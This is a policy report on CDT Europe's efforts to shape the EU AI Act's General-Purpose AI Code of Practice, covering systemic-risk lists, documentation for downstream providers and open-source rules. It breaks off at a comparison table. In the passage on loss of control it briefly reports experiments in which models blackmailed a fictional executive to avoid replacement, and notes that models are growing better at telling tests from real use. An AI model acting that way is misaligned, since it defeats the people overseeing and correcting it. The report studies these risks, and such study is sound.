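# CDT Europe and the implementation of the EU AI Act: the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the Digital Omnibus

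## CDT Europe and the rules it set out to influence

The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe) is a non-profit organisation in Brussels that works on European technology law from a human-rights standpoint. Since 2024 it has devoted a good part of its work to the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha recounts in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules when regulators around the world had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. But many of the Act's rules are short and abstract. For example, some developers must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", but the Act gives little detail on how. *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024), a guide for campaigners and their funders,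 points out that the law relies largely on later documents, such as codes of practice, templates and technical standards, to turn its requirements into procedures and benchmarks. After the Act was adopted, CDT Europe tried to shape one of these documents, the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and then to stop the EU from delaying or reopening the Act.

### The organisation

CDT Europe (2025) describes itself as part of "CDT Global", which has offices in Washington and Brussels. The Brussels office is legally separate from the Washington organisation, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). According to CDT's *Europe Office* page, it is an international non-profit under Belgian law with its own board. ECOOM's *Center for Democracy and Technology*, an entry in a Flemish register of organisations, gives its founding date as 26 February 2019.

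The separation between the two organisations matters most for funding. CDT Europe takes no donations from private companies. Its funders in 2022 were foundations and funds, among them the Open Society Foundations, Civitates, the Omidyar Network and the Mozilla Foundation. CDT in Washington does take company money. CDT's *Financials* page puts its American income for 2024 at $10.5 million, with 24% from corporations. Google and Meta each gave at least $500,000, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft at least $100,000 each, OpenAI at least $50,000 and Anthropic at least $10,000. Several of these companies make models that the code of practice covers. CDT says its funders have no influence over its work. Because CDT Europe refuses company donations, concerns about corporate influence on it would have to centre on its tie to CDT in Washington. Some money does seem to support work in both places. The Ford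 Foundation's *Center for Democracy and Technology* grant, which gives CDT $4.6 million from February 2024 to January 2028, lists both Europe and the United States as places that benefit.

In *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*, the European AI & Society Fund announced a grant of €120,000 over two years for CDT Europe to monitor the AI Act's implementation, involve other civil society groups in it and respond to "the push towards deregulation". The fund wants its grantees to defend the Act's safeguards, and CDT Europe shares that aim.

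The Brussels team appears to be small. A staff list at CDT has about forty job titles, three of which name CDT Europe, although a few others, such as the head of the Equity and Data Programme, also belong to Brussels. Asha Allen is Director and Secretary General, according to MFRR's *Asha Allen*, a profile from the Media Freedom Rapid Response project. Laura Lazaro Cabrera is Deputy Director and runs Equity and Data, one of three programmes and the one that handles AI; she appeared in both roles on the programme of the Council of Europe's *Beyond the algorithm* conference in September 2026. She oversees the work on the AI Act and led CDT Europe's position on the later proposal to amend it, as a speaker profile, CPDP's *Laura Lazaro Cabrera*, records. (CPDP is a conference series on privacy and data protection.)

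While the EU institutions were negotiating the Act, CDT Europe argued for a law based on people's rights rather than on levels of risk, and it supported the European Parliament's plan to make organisations assess the impact on fundamental rights before deploying a high-risk system. *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin* reported that the group was also drafting its own definition of an AI system, because it thought the definitions chosen by the Parliament and the Council of member states were both vague enough to leave dangerous loopholes (Ceraulo and Reis, 2023).

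### Models and systems

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from uses it bans to uses it does not regulate, and adds separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It defines a GPAI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. A model becomes part of an AI system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface.

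A hiring tool can involve three companies with different roles under the Act. Company A trains a large language model, the type of model behind chatbots. Company B pays for access to it and builds software that reads CVs and ranks applicants. Company C, a supermarket chain, uses B's software to choose whom to interview. A is the provider of a GPAI model. B is the provider of an AI system and, in relation to A, a "downstream provider". C is a "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. B's tool is a high-risk AI system because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a sensitive area. B's use of the model does not make the model itself high-risk, and A may never learn that the tool exists.

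Article 53 of the AI Act sets out the basic duties of providers of general-purpose AI models. They must keep technical documentation that authorities can request, give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

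If A's model does carry systemic risk, Article 55 adds heavier obligations. A must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. A must also keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises GPAI models.

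So a lot hangs on the definition of systemic risk, which has several parts:

- The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced GPAI models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
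- It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for instance from A's model into hundreds of products like B's.

The Act does not settle whether every provider of a top model must assess discrimination as a systemic risk. The definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights, and the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example, in the same passage as help with chemical or biological weapons. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and quite modest models can discriminate. The people who drafted the code of practice had to take a position on this question.

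Deciding which *models* fall under Article 55 is more mechanical. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would come to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP if trained on 15 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^25 if trained on 20 trillion, which is over it. Once a model meets the threshold, its provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its number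 of business users.

B's duties differ because they concern one known use. As provider of a high-risk system, B must run a risk-management process, check its data for possible bias, keep technical documentation, build in logging, write instructions for users, make human oversight possible, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. It must also complete a conformity assessment before selling the tool. Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those doing a narrow procedural task, are exempt, but the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and ranking applicants on their personal data will usually count as profiling. C must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and tell workers and applicants about it. C does not have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment that CDT Europe had asked for. The final Act places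 that duty mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit-scoring and some insurance systems, so a city council using the same software would have to do one.

If the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, the cause could be A's training data, B's instructions to the model or C's choice of criteria. B is responsible for examining the tool but did not train the model, so it depends on what A discloses. A itself must look for the problem only if the model carries systemic risk and discrimination counts as one of those risks. CDT Europe's comments on the code addressed both the list of risks and the information that A must give B.

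### The timetable as enacted

The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force twenty days later. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from a German body for workplace-safety standards, sets out the staggered start under Article 113. With the transitional rule for older models added, the schedule looked like this:

| Date | What starts under the 2024 text |
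|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers; duties for Annex III high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products; GPAI duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |

For a year, A would have legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce with fines. After that, fines could reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. B and C had until August 2026. An amending act that the Council of the European Union (2026) approved on 29 June 2026 changed parts of this schedule.

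### What signing a code of practice brings

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that spell out the GPAI duties in Articles 53 and 55. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is the result. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still document its model and, where Article 55 applies, assess and mitigate systemic risks.

A signatory to the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor such a standard must work out another adequate means of compliance for itself and demonstrate it to the Commission. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

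Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, give providers stronger protection than the Code does. If a provider follows one, the law presumes that it complies with the duties the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees must rebut that presumption. The Code creates no such presumption, so a provider can point to its signature and to what it did under the Code, but the AI Office can still conclude that it fell short of the Act.

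The Commission can also approve a code by implementing act, a type of secondary EU legislation, which gives the code general validity across the Union. It could have written common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025.

### The drafting procedure

The AI Office opened a call for participants on 30 July 2024 and held the first plenary online on 30 September, with nearly 1,000 participants. They included model providers, downstream providers, industry associations, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page of March 2025. Member states followed the work through the AI Board, where their representatives sit, and public agencies from around the world could attend as observers. A wider consultation on general-purpose AI received more than 430 responses.

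The plenary split into four working groups. The first covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered systemic risk, with one on identifying and assessing it, one on technical mitigation, and one on how companies should govern it internally. The AI Office selected each group's chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had put themselves forward. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group on technical mitigation. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts, while the AI Office coordinated the discussions and documented their outcomes.

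Three rounds of drafting were to follow the opening plenary. Participants could comment during the working-group meetings or in writing within two weeks, and CDT Europe sent written comments on the first draft. As the companies the Code addresses, providers of GPAI models had dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs in addition to their seats in the plenary. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft to discuss.

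The second round began on 19 December 2024, when the AI Office published the second draft of the Code and opened a survey for feedback. The working groups met in the week of 13 January 2025, the provider workshops followed a week later, and a plenary on 27 January summed up the round. The third draft came out on 11 March. The AI Office was also preparing its own template for the public summary of training data, and participants in the Code could comment on it until 31 January.

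The Commission expected to present the final Code at a closing plenary in May 2025 or later. The AI Office and the AI Board would then assess it and publish their assessment, and the Commission could decide whether to approve it.

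## Comments on the early drafts of the Code, November 2024 to January 2025

The first draft of the Code came out on 14 November 2024. Laura Caroli observed in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, that the transparency section rarely went much further than the wording of the Act. The more valuable additions concerned models with systemic risk, beginning with a taxonomy of the systemic risks that signatories would have to assess and mitigate.

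CDT Europe sent its comments as two documents. The published file appears to contain both, since its footnotes restart at 1 halfway through. The first half covers the taxonomy and free expression, and the second covers documentation and open-source models.

### The list of risks

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks in this order: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance appeared below the list, among examples of further risks that signatories "may identify". The chairs left CSAM and NCII as an open question for participants.

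CDT Europe called this prioritisation "backwards". It began with the Act's definition of risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. It argued that providers have limited staff and money and will spend them on the risks the Code names, so putting poorly evidenced risks first would leave less for harms that are already happening. CDT Europe wanted the Code to list risks from least to most speculative, or to state clearly that the order had no significance.

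CDT Europe also wanted to broaden the entry on discrimination, which covered only "large-scale illegal discrimination". The words "large-scale" could lead a provider to neglect harm to a small minority, although protecting minorities is the main purpose of anti-discrimination law. The word "illegal" limited the entry to characteristics that EU law already protects, while equality bodies have explored adding others, such as socio-economic and health status. It was also unclear how existing law applies to AI models, so a cautious legal department might settle for narrow tests. CDT Europe proposed covering bias in any decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, a test borrowed from EU data protection law. This would include bias in a hiring tool's decisions, even if the bias was lawful.

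On CSAM, CDT Europe pointed to research that had found the material in training data and shown that models trained on it could produce more. The detection methods known to work look for images that authorities have already identified, so they do little against new ones. On NCII, it drew on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which already treats gender-based violence as a systemic risk for the largest platforms. It seemed odd to make platforms assess the spread of these images but leave out the models that generate them.

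CDT Europe based its case for adding privacy partly on studies in which models reproduced personal data from their training material. One found that larger models memorise more. This matters because the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, a requirement CDT Europe otherwise paid little attention to. Its evidence of bias came from existing models and included studies of hiring and of race-based medical advice. These studies show that the harm is real, but not that it is specific to the most capable models.

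### Speculative and evidenced risks

CDT Europe's main source for its claim that cyber and CBRN risks lacked evidence was *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. The paper concerns marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. If a textbook explains how to grow a pathogen as well as a chatbot does, the chatbot's marginal risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues found that most existing research did not make this comparison, so nobody could say how much risk open models added.

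This supports the claim that the evidence was thin but doesn't establish that the risk was low. CDT Europe also cited a July 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which found too little evidence either to justify restricting open models or to rule out restrictions later. Both documents are about models that anyone can download, whereas the Code also covers closed ones.

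The chairs had already partly answered this point in the first draft. Its drafting principles called for stricter measures for "more significant risks or uncertain risks of severe harm", unless a provider could robustly show that the harm was extremely unlikely. A hypothetical example shows why this can be reasonable. A harm that is 90% likely and causes 1 unit of damage has an expected damage of 0.9, while one that is 0.1% likely and causes 10,000 units has an expected damage of 10. But if the likelihood of the second harm is really one in a million, its expected damage falls to 0.01. The ranking therefore depends on a probability that nobody could estimate well in 2024, so both sides were in effect guessing.

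Two further points support the chairs' position. The chairs were writing for models that companies would release in 2025 and later, so evidence about the models of 2023 and early 2024 was of limited use. Waiting is also riskier when the harm is irreversible, as with a biological attack, than when a provider can correct a model after release, as with bias, although the people a biased model has already wronged will have suffered real harm.

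The argument about scarce resources also seems weaker than CDT Europe suggested. The chairs assumed that only a few providers would have models with systemic risk. Training such a model is expensive, and most companies that can afford it can also afford to test for more than one kind of harm. CDT Europe itself wanted a longer list. The argument is stronger for the small firms and collaborative open-source projects CDT Europe had in mind, if any of them cross the threshold.

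ITIF's *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation ‘Future-Proof AI Act’* (2024), from another Washington think tank, had also drawn this distinction in September, when it asked the AI Office to separate actual from speculative risk. But ITIF wanted the Code to focus on promoting innovation and adoption, while CDT Europe wanted providers to do more about rights.

Later evidence has been hard on the word "speculative", most clearly for cyber offence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The model had done most of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which appeared in February 2026, found that criminals and state-linked attackers were actively using general-purpose AI. (Its chair was Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired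 one of the Code's working groups.)

The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Neither case proves that a model has made an attack more likely. But CDT Europe had doubted the risk from "current or imminent models", and six months later a leading developer could not rule it out for its own model.

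Loss of control is the hardest case to settle, partly because the first draft defined it so loosely. In experiments Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, though the scenarios were artificial. The 2026 safety report judged that the systems of the time could not yet escape human control, but that they were getting better at working autonomously and at telling tests from real use. Models have become considerably more capable since then. CDT Europe complained in 2024 that nobody knew how to evaluate this risk. That complaint is much weaker now, because researchers test for the behaviours that would make up a loss of control.

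CDT Europe's argument for adding bias, CSAM and NCII to the list still holds. The evidence on those harms was good in 2024, and taking biological weapons seriously is no reason to leave them off. CDT Europe would have had a stronger case if it had asked only for additions and not ranked the other risks as less deserving.

### Free expression

The second argument was that vague categories might lead providers to restrict their models too much. The entry on persuasion and manipulation included large-scale "disinformation or misinformation" and "loss of trust in the media". CDT Europe pointed out that every election campaign and every advertisement tries to persuade, and that people's views of what counts as disinformation often depend on their politics. A provider that must reduce such a risk can simply make its model refuse anything contentious. Biology raises a similar problem, since the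 analysis used to develop a vaccine can resemble the analysis used to develop a weapon.

The first draft mentioned fundamental rights in general but did not name free expression. CDT Europe asked the chairs to name it, to define the risks more narrowly, and to encourage mitigations that don't depend on judging content, such as looking for suspicious patterns of behaviour. It warned that its own proposals could also restrict expression, since clumsy measures against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery could block sex education or make a model worse at producing material unrelated to sex.

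### What downstream providers get to see

The first draft set out the documentation duties in a table, with one column of ticks for the AI Office and national authorities and another for downstream providers. Some items were ticked only for the AI Office and national authorities, including the design and training process, the methods for detecting unsuitable or biased data, and the tests and their results.

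These omissions are awkward for a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model. It has to examine its tool for bias, but the results of the model provider's own tests go only to the authorities, and only if they ask. CDT Europe wanted downstream providers to receive everything in those rows. It also wanted model providers to explain why they had chosen particular tests, what the tests could not measure and how to interpret the results for a specific use. If a model provider had found a problem and not addressed it, downstream companies should know, because they would have to deal with it themselves.

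This part of the submission draws on *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, a September 2024 report by Amy Winecoff and Miranda Bogen of CDT's AI Governance Lab. They reviewed proposed methods of documenting AI and research on how documentation works in practice, and stressed that documentation has to suit the people who will use it. CDT Europe cited the report in arguing that a downstream company can't judge whether a model suits its product without knowing the model's design choices and the reasons for them. It requested guidance on interpreting test results on similar grounds.

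The obstacle was largely legal. The Act lists information for authorities in one annex and information for downstream providers in a shorter one, and the table followed that division. However, the shorter annex is only a minimum, and Article 53 also imposes a broader duty to help downstream providers understand the model. The chairs could have asked for more, but that would have meant a dispute over trade secrets. Caroli expected providers to object to transparency on those grounds. In December, Boniface de Champris, policy manager at CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, said that even the second draft would jeopardise trade secrets and confidential information (CCIA Europe, 2024).

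CDT Europe noted that the chairs might have meant downstream companies to get the missing details from the safety reports that providers were to publish under the draft. But only models with systemic risk would have such reports, and the draft did not explain how the reports related to the documentation table.

### Open-source models

An acceptable use policy sets out what users may and may not do with a model. The Act requires providers to disclose the policies "applicable" to their models. CDT Europe read this as a duty to disclose a policy if there is one. The first draft went further and specified ten elements that a valid policy should contain, including a list of forbidden uses and criteria for closing users' accounts.

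Most open-source licences allow any use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, rules out licences that bar particular fields of activity. One reason is that developers combine software from many sources, which becomes difficult when each component has its own prohibitions. CDT Europe asked the chairs to present the ten elements as desirable and to make clear that open-source providers need not have a policy.

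The immediate stakes were fairly small because the Act exempts most open-source models. But the exemption depends on what counts as a "free and open-source licence", and CDT Europe wanted guidance on that too. Some newer licences, known as RAIL licences, let people share a model freely but prohibit certain harmful uses. If they qualify for the exemption, more developers may adopt them. CDT Europe took no position on whether that would be good, but asked the chairs to at least set out the possible interpretations. It also asked what security measures open-source developers must take before releasing a model, since they intend to publish it anyway.

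### The second draft

The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). CDT Europe may therefore have had no influence on a change that matches one of its requests. The table compares CDT Europe's main requests with the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

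| CDT Europe's request | Second draft |
|---|---|
| Remove "large-scale" and "illegal" from the entry on discrimination | Both stay |
| Add CSAM, NCII, privacy and mass surveillance as systemic risks | Named only as "additional risks for consideration" |
| Reorder the list or call its order random | Discrimination moves from last of six to fourth of five; no statement about the order |
| Define risks more narrowly | Largely met |
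| Protect free expression by name | One note in the taxonomy |
| Give downstream providers design, bias and testing details | Still for authorities only |
| Require no acceptable use policy of open-source providers | "Essential elements" stay |

The clearest gains were for free expression. The taxonomy no longer listed disinformation, misinformation or loss of trust in the media, and instead had an entry on "large-scale, harmful manipulation". The CBRN entry gained a note protecting legitimate research. However, the chairs named freedom of expression in a note limiting the entry on discrimination, the one risk that CDT Europe had wanted to widen. Another note excluded intentional misuse from the discrimination entry. But that entry now gave high-stakes automated decisions as an example, which is close to the test CDT Europe had proposed.

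The new category of additional risks slightly strengthened the treatment of CSAM and NCII, which the first draft had left as an open question. It is unclear how much the category required, because signatories "commit to considering" these risks in one passage but are only invited to draw on the list in another. A provider had to define the level of risk it would find unacceptable for a selected risk such as cyber offence and explain how it would stay below that level, whereas it could consider NCII, decide that the risk was not systemic and take no further action.

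The chairs moved further from CDT Europe on the order of priorities. They published the considerations behind their selection, including whether a harm arrives quickly, whether it is irreversible and whether a few people can cause it. A biological attack fits all three, while discrimination, which usually builds up over many separate decisions, fits them poorly. The chairs also added a reference to the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. The AI Office suggested that the list might belong in its own guidelines, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for companies that don't sign the Code.

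The second draft asked providers to document how they had dealt with bias, personal data and CSAM in their training data. This was part of what CDT Europe had requested, but this information too was for the authorities. A new measure made matters worse for open-source developers. It would require all signatories to prohibit copyright-infringing uses in their terms or acceptable use policies, and the copyright chapter had no open-source exemption.

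The chairs cautioned that the parts they had left unchanged might be ones they had not got to. Outside reactions differed widely. Küsters (2025), in the European policy institute paper *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, found the draft significantly improved but still ambiguous in places. CCIA Europe thought it fell short of the first draft in critical areas. CAIDP, a civil society group working on AI policy, counted thirty uses of "are encouraged" and asked for firm requirements instead. It also wanted the Code to recognise "violations of fundamental rights at scale" as a systemic risk.

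## The third draft and the final Code, from March 2025

The chairs published the third draft on 11 March 2025, after receiving 336 submissions on the second. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2025) sets out two commitments for all providers of GPAI models and sixteen more for providers of models with systemic risk. The chairs also decided, against CDT Europe's position, which risks every signatory with such a model would have to examine.

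Four risks stayed on the mandatory list: cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Discrimination, which was on the second draft's list, moved to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration". The appendix also covered privacy, free expression, CSAM, NCII, and risks to critical infrastructure, the environment and democratic processes. The chairs wrote that some of the risks left off the mandatory list were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act and other laws dealt with them better.

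Open-source developers did better, because the third draft exempted models released under a free and open-source licence from the duty to prohibit copyright-infringing uses.

### A biased model under the third draft

Suppose company A has signed the Code, and its language model, which carries systemic risk, rates job applicants lower when they write in a non-standard dialect. Discrimination is not one of the four mandatory risks, so A must select it for assessment only if A can reasonably foresee that the model will pose the risk and the risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. A's engineers notice that older and weaker models mark down the same applicants. They conclude that the bias has little to do with advanced capabilities and leave it out of the assessment.

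After that, A does not have to work out how the bias could cause harm, measure it or decide how much of it would be acceptable. A also does not have to set risk tiers for it, which are measurable levels of risk that include at least one the provider must treat as unacceptable. Independent external assessors examine the model before release, but only for the risks A has identified, and they do not have to check whether A's list is complete. A must document its selection of risks in a report to the AI Office, which could challenge the omission. Company B, whose hiring tool inherits the bias, would see A's reasoning only if A chose to share it.

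If A did select discrimination, it would have to analyse the risk, set criteria for accepting it and submit it to external assessment. Tiers would still be optional, because the draft required them only for the four listed risks. The chairs explained that tiers might not suit other risks. They had a point, as it is easier to say when a model's hacking ability becomes unacceptable than to say how much discrimination is tolerable. But CDT Europe valued tiers because they made companies commit to red lines in advance, and it wanted the same safeguard for fundamental rights.

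### The dispute over the definition

The dispute was about the Act's requirement that a systemic risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models, which the chairs read literally. CDT Europe responded on 18 March with a seven-page paper, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It objected that the chairs were testing for capability twice, because a model enters the stricter regime on the basis of its capabilities and the draft then applied the same test to each of its risks.

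CDT Europe also thought that scale should count, because an ordinary bias can become a very large one when thousands of products use the same model. Recital 110, the part of the preamble that mentions discrimination, also says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. Recital 111 calls the thresholds for these models "strong predictors" of systemic risk, which CDT Europe took as a sign that any model above them deserves broad scrutiny. The paper also drew on Article 41, which lets the Commission write its own rules if technical standards neglect fundamental rights. CDT Europe argued that it would be strange to reject a standard for neglecting those rights but accept a code that did the same.

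The wording supports the chairs' position more than CDT Europe acknowledged. "Reach" appears in the definition, but only as one way a risk can have a significant impact on the EU market. The risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

However, the chairs can't have applied "specific" strictly either. Cyber offence and harmful manipulation stayed on the list, even though fairly weak models can write phishing emails and persuasive propaganda. The chairs presumably meant that these risks become much worse as models improve. If so, whether discrimination belongs on the list depends partly on evidence, and CDT Europe could point to a study.

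### The dialect study

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether language models judge people by how they write. They paired social media posts in African American English with versions in standard American English. They put each text into a prompt that asked about its author without mentioning race, and compared how likely the model was to complete the prompt with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". They tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

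The models associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted about 69% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62% when it was in standard English. Larger models handled the dialect better and expressed less open racism, but their covert prejudice was stronger. Training with human feedback, a common way of making models more polite, did not remove the covert prejudice.

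CDT Europe cited this work as proof that fundamental rights risks "emerge from high-impact capabilities". The study supports a weaker claim. Small models showed the prejudice too, so advanced capabilities do not create it, although it was worse in larger models. The study also covers only one American dialect, and a European regulator would want to know whether speakers of, say, Bavarian German or Moroccan French face the same prejudice. Still, A's shortcut of assuming that a bias found in an old model matters no more in a new one looks unsafe given this result.

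### Support from lawmakers and other groups

Members of four political groups in the European Parliament, all of whom had negotiated the Act, took a similar position in a letter that became public on 25 March. The official who had led the negotiations for Spain's Council presidency also signed it. They told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, that the chairs had confused the question of which models fall under the stricter rules with the question of which risks providers must assess. Capabilities help to decide the first, they argued, but the provider of any such model has to assess all its systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. The letter is good evidence of what these negotiators meant to agree, but weaker evidence of what the law requires, because the definition they adopted ties the risk itself to capabilities.

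CDT Europe then co-signed *Civil society’s urgent warning* with groups including the children's rights organisation 5Rights, ARTICLE 19 and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The chairs had argued in their explainer that the Code should make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of those frameworks made a serious attempt to cover human rights and child sexual abuse material, so a code modelled on them would leave out the harms that companies were already neglecting.

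They also rejected the idea that risks to rights arise mainly in finished products, because how a company trains and adjusts a model also affects those risks. In a separate statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute compared GPAI models to car engines, which governments regulate directly instead of certifying every car that contains one. The comparison works for bias in A's training data, but less well for harm that starts when C, the supermarket chain, chooses unfair criteria for the job.

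On 28 March Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe made the case to a wider audience in an op-ed with two outside co-authors, *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025). The op-ed used the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a test. By its makers' account, R1 took too little computing power to cross the Act's threshold, but the Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk, for example because of its number of users. Under the draft, DeepSeek could then sign the Code and do nothing about bias. This makes the chairs' approach awkward, because the Commission might designate a model for its reach while the Code gave little weight to the harms that reach makes worse.

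The op-ed also pointed out that Recital 110 draws heavily on the Hiroshima code of conduct, an earlier international text under which AI developers commit to pay attention to bias and privacy. This matters legally because the AI Office must take international approaches into account under Article 56.

Some companies also disliked the list. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, commented on the third draft in *EU AI Act*, repeating its earlier objections to the four selected risks. It wanted companies to be able to focus on more immediate concerns.

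### Whether other laws fill the gap

The chairs' second justification was that other laws already covered the optional risks. CDT Europe went through those laws one by one in the strongest part of its paper.

The AI Act's rules on systems apply fully only to high-risk uses. The provider of a general chatbot built on A's model may only have to tell people that they are talking to a machine. B's hiring tool is high-risk, so B must manage the risks that it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving users information. CDT Europe went too far in concluding that this duty would not cover risks originating in the model, because B can test for bias, filter the model's answers or switch to another supplier. But B cannot retrain A's model, and the draft still let A withhold from B the steps it had taken to detect bias in its data.

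The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when a company trains a model on personal data, but what it requires is uncertain. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board left regulators to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and listed possible safeguards without prescribing any. CDT Europe wanted the Code to make these safeguards standard practice.

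The Digital Services Act requires assessments of fundamental rights risks only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that sells access to a model but runs no such service has no such duty. The Digital Markets Act is an odder choice because it regulates the market power of a few large "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess fundamental rights.

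So the chairs could fairly say that other laws covered some of these harms. But none of those laws required the developer of a powerful model to check it for discrimination before release, as CDT Europe wanted the Code to do.

### Complaints about the drafting

CDT Europe's paper dealt mostly with the text. Sharper accusations about how the chairs had arrived at it came from documents CDT Europe signed with others, or from other people. The civil society letter said that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors wrote that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". Such pressure could explain why the chairs downgraded so many risks, but so could a sincere belief in their reading of the definition.

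In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*. The report found that model providers had a structural advantage. They had their own workshops with the chairs, while civil society participants in large online meetings could often do little more than vote for questions they wanted answered. The two groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, about the Commission's use of consultancies with commercial ties to the technology industry.

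The law allows for some difference in access. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, and says that civil society and others may support the process. Providers also know best whether a measure is workable. But a company that explains why a test is impractical can use the same meeting to argue for a shorter list of risks, and outsiders can't check whether it did.

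The chairs stressed that they were independent and had no financial interests, and that every participant could respond to written surveys. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) also announced the chairs' plans for more workshops for civil society and downstream companies. A workshop for civil society took place on 24 March, thirteen days after the draft came out and six days before comments closed, which was late to reopen a question as basic as the list of risks.

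CDT Europe, speaking only for itself, also objected to the third draft's rules on public disclosure. It said that the second draft had encouraged companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, and that the third made secrecy the default by requiring publication only where necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The chairs wrote in their notes that the second draft had *required* publication, with redactions, which would make the retreat larger than CDT Europe described. They said they made the change to align the Code more closely with the AI Act. CAIDP also complained that the third draft moved away from the Act's spirit on transparency and fundamental rights.

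### What the final Code changed

The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May. The part on systemic risk is the Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It compares with the third draft as follows:

| | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | The same four |
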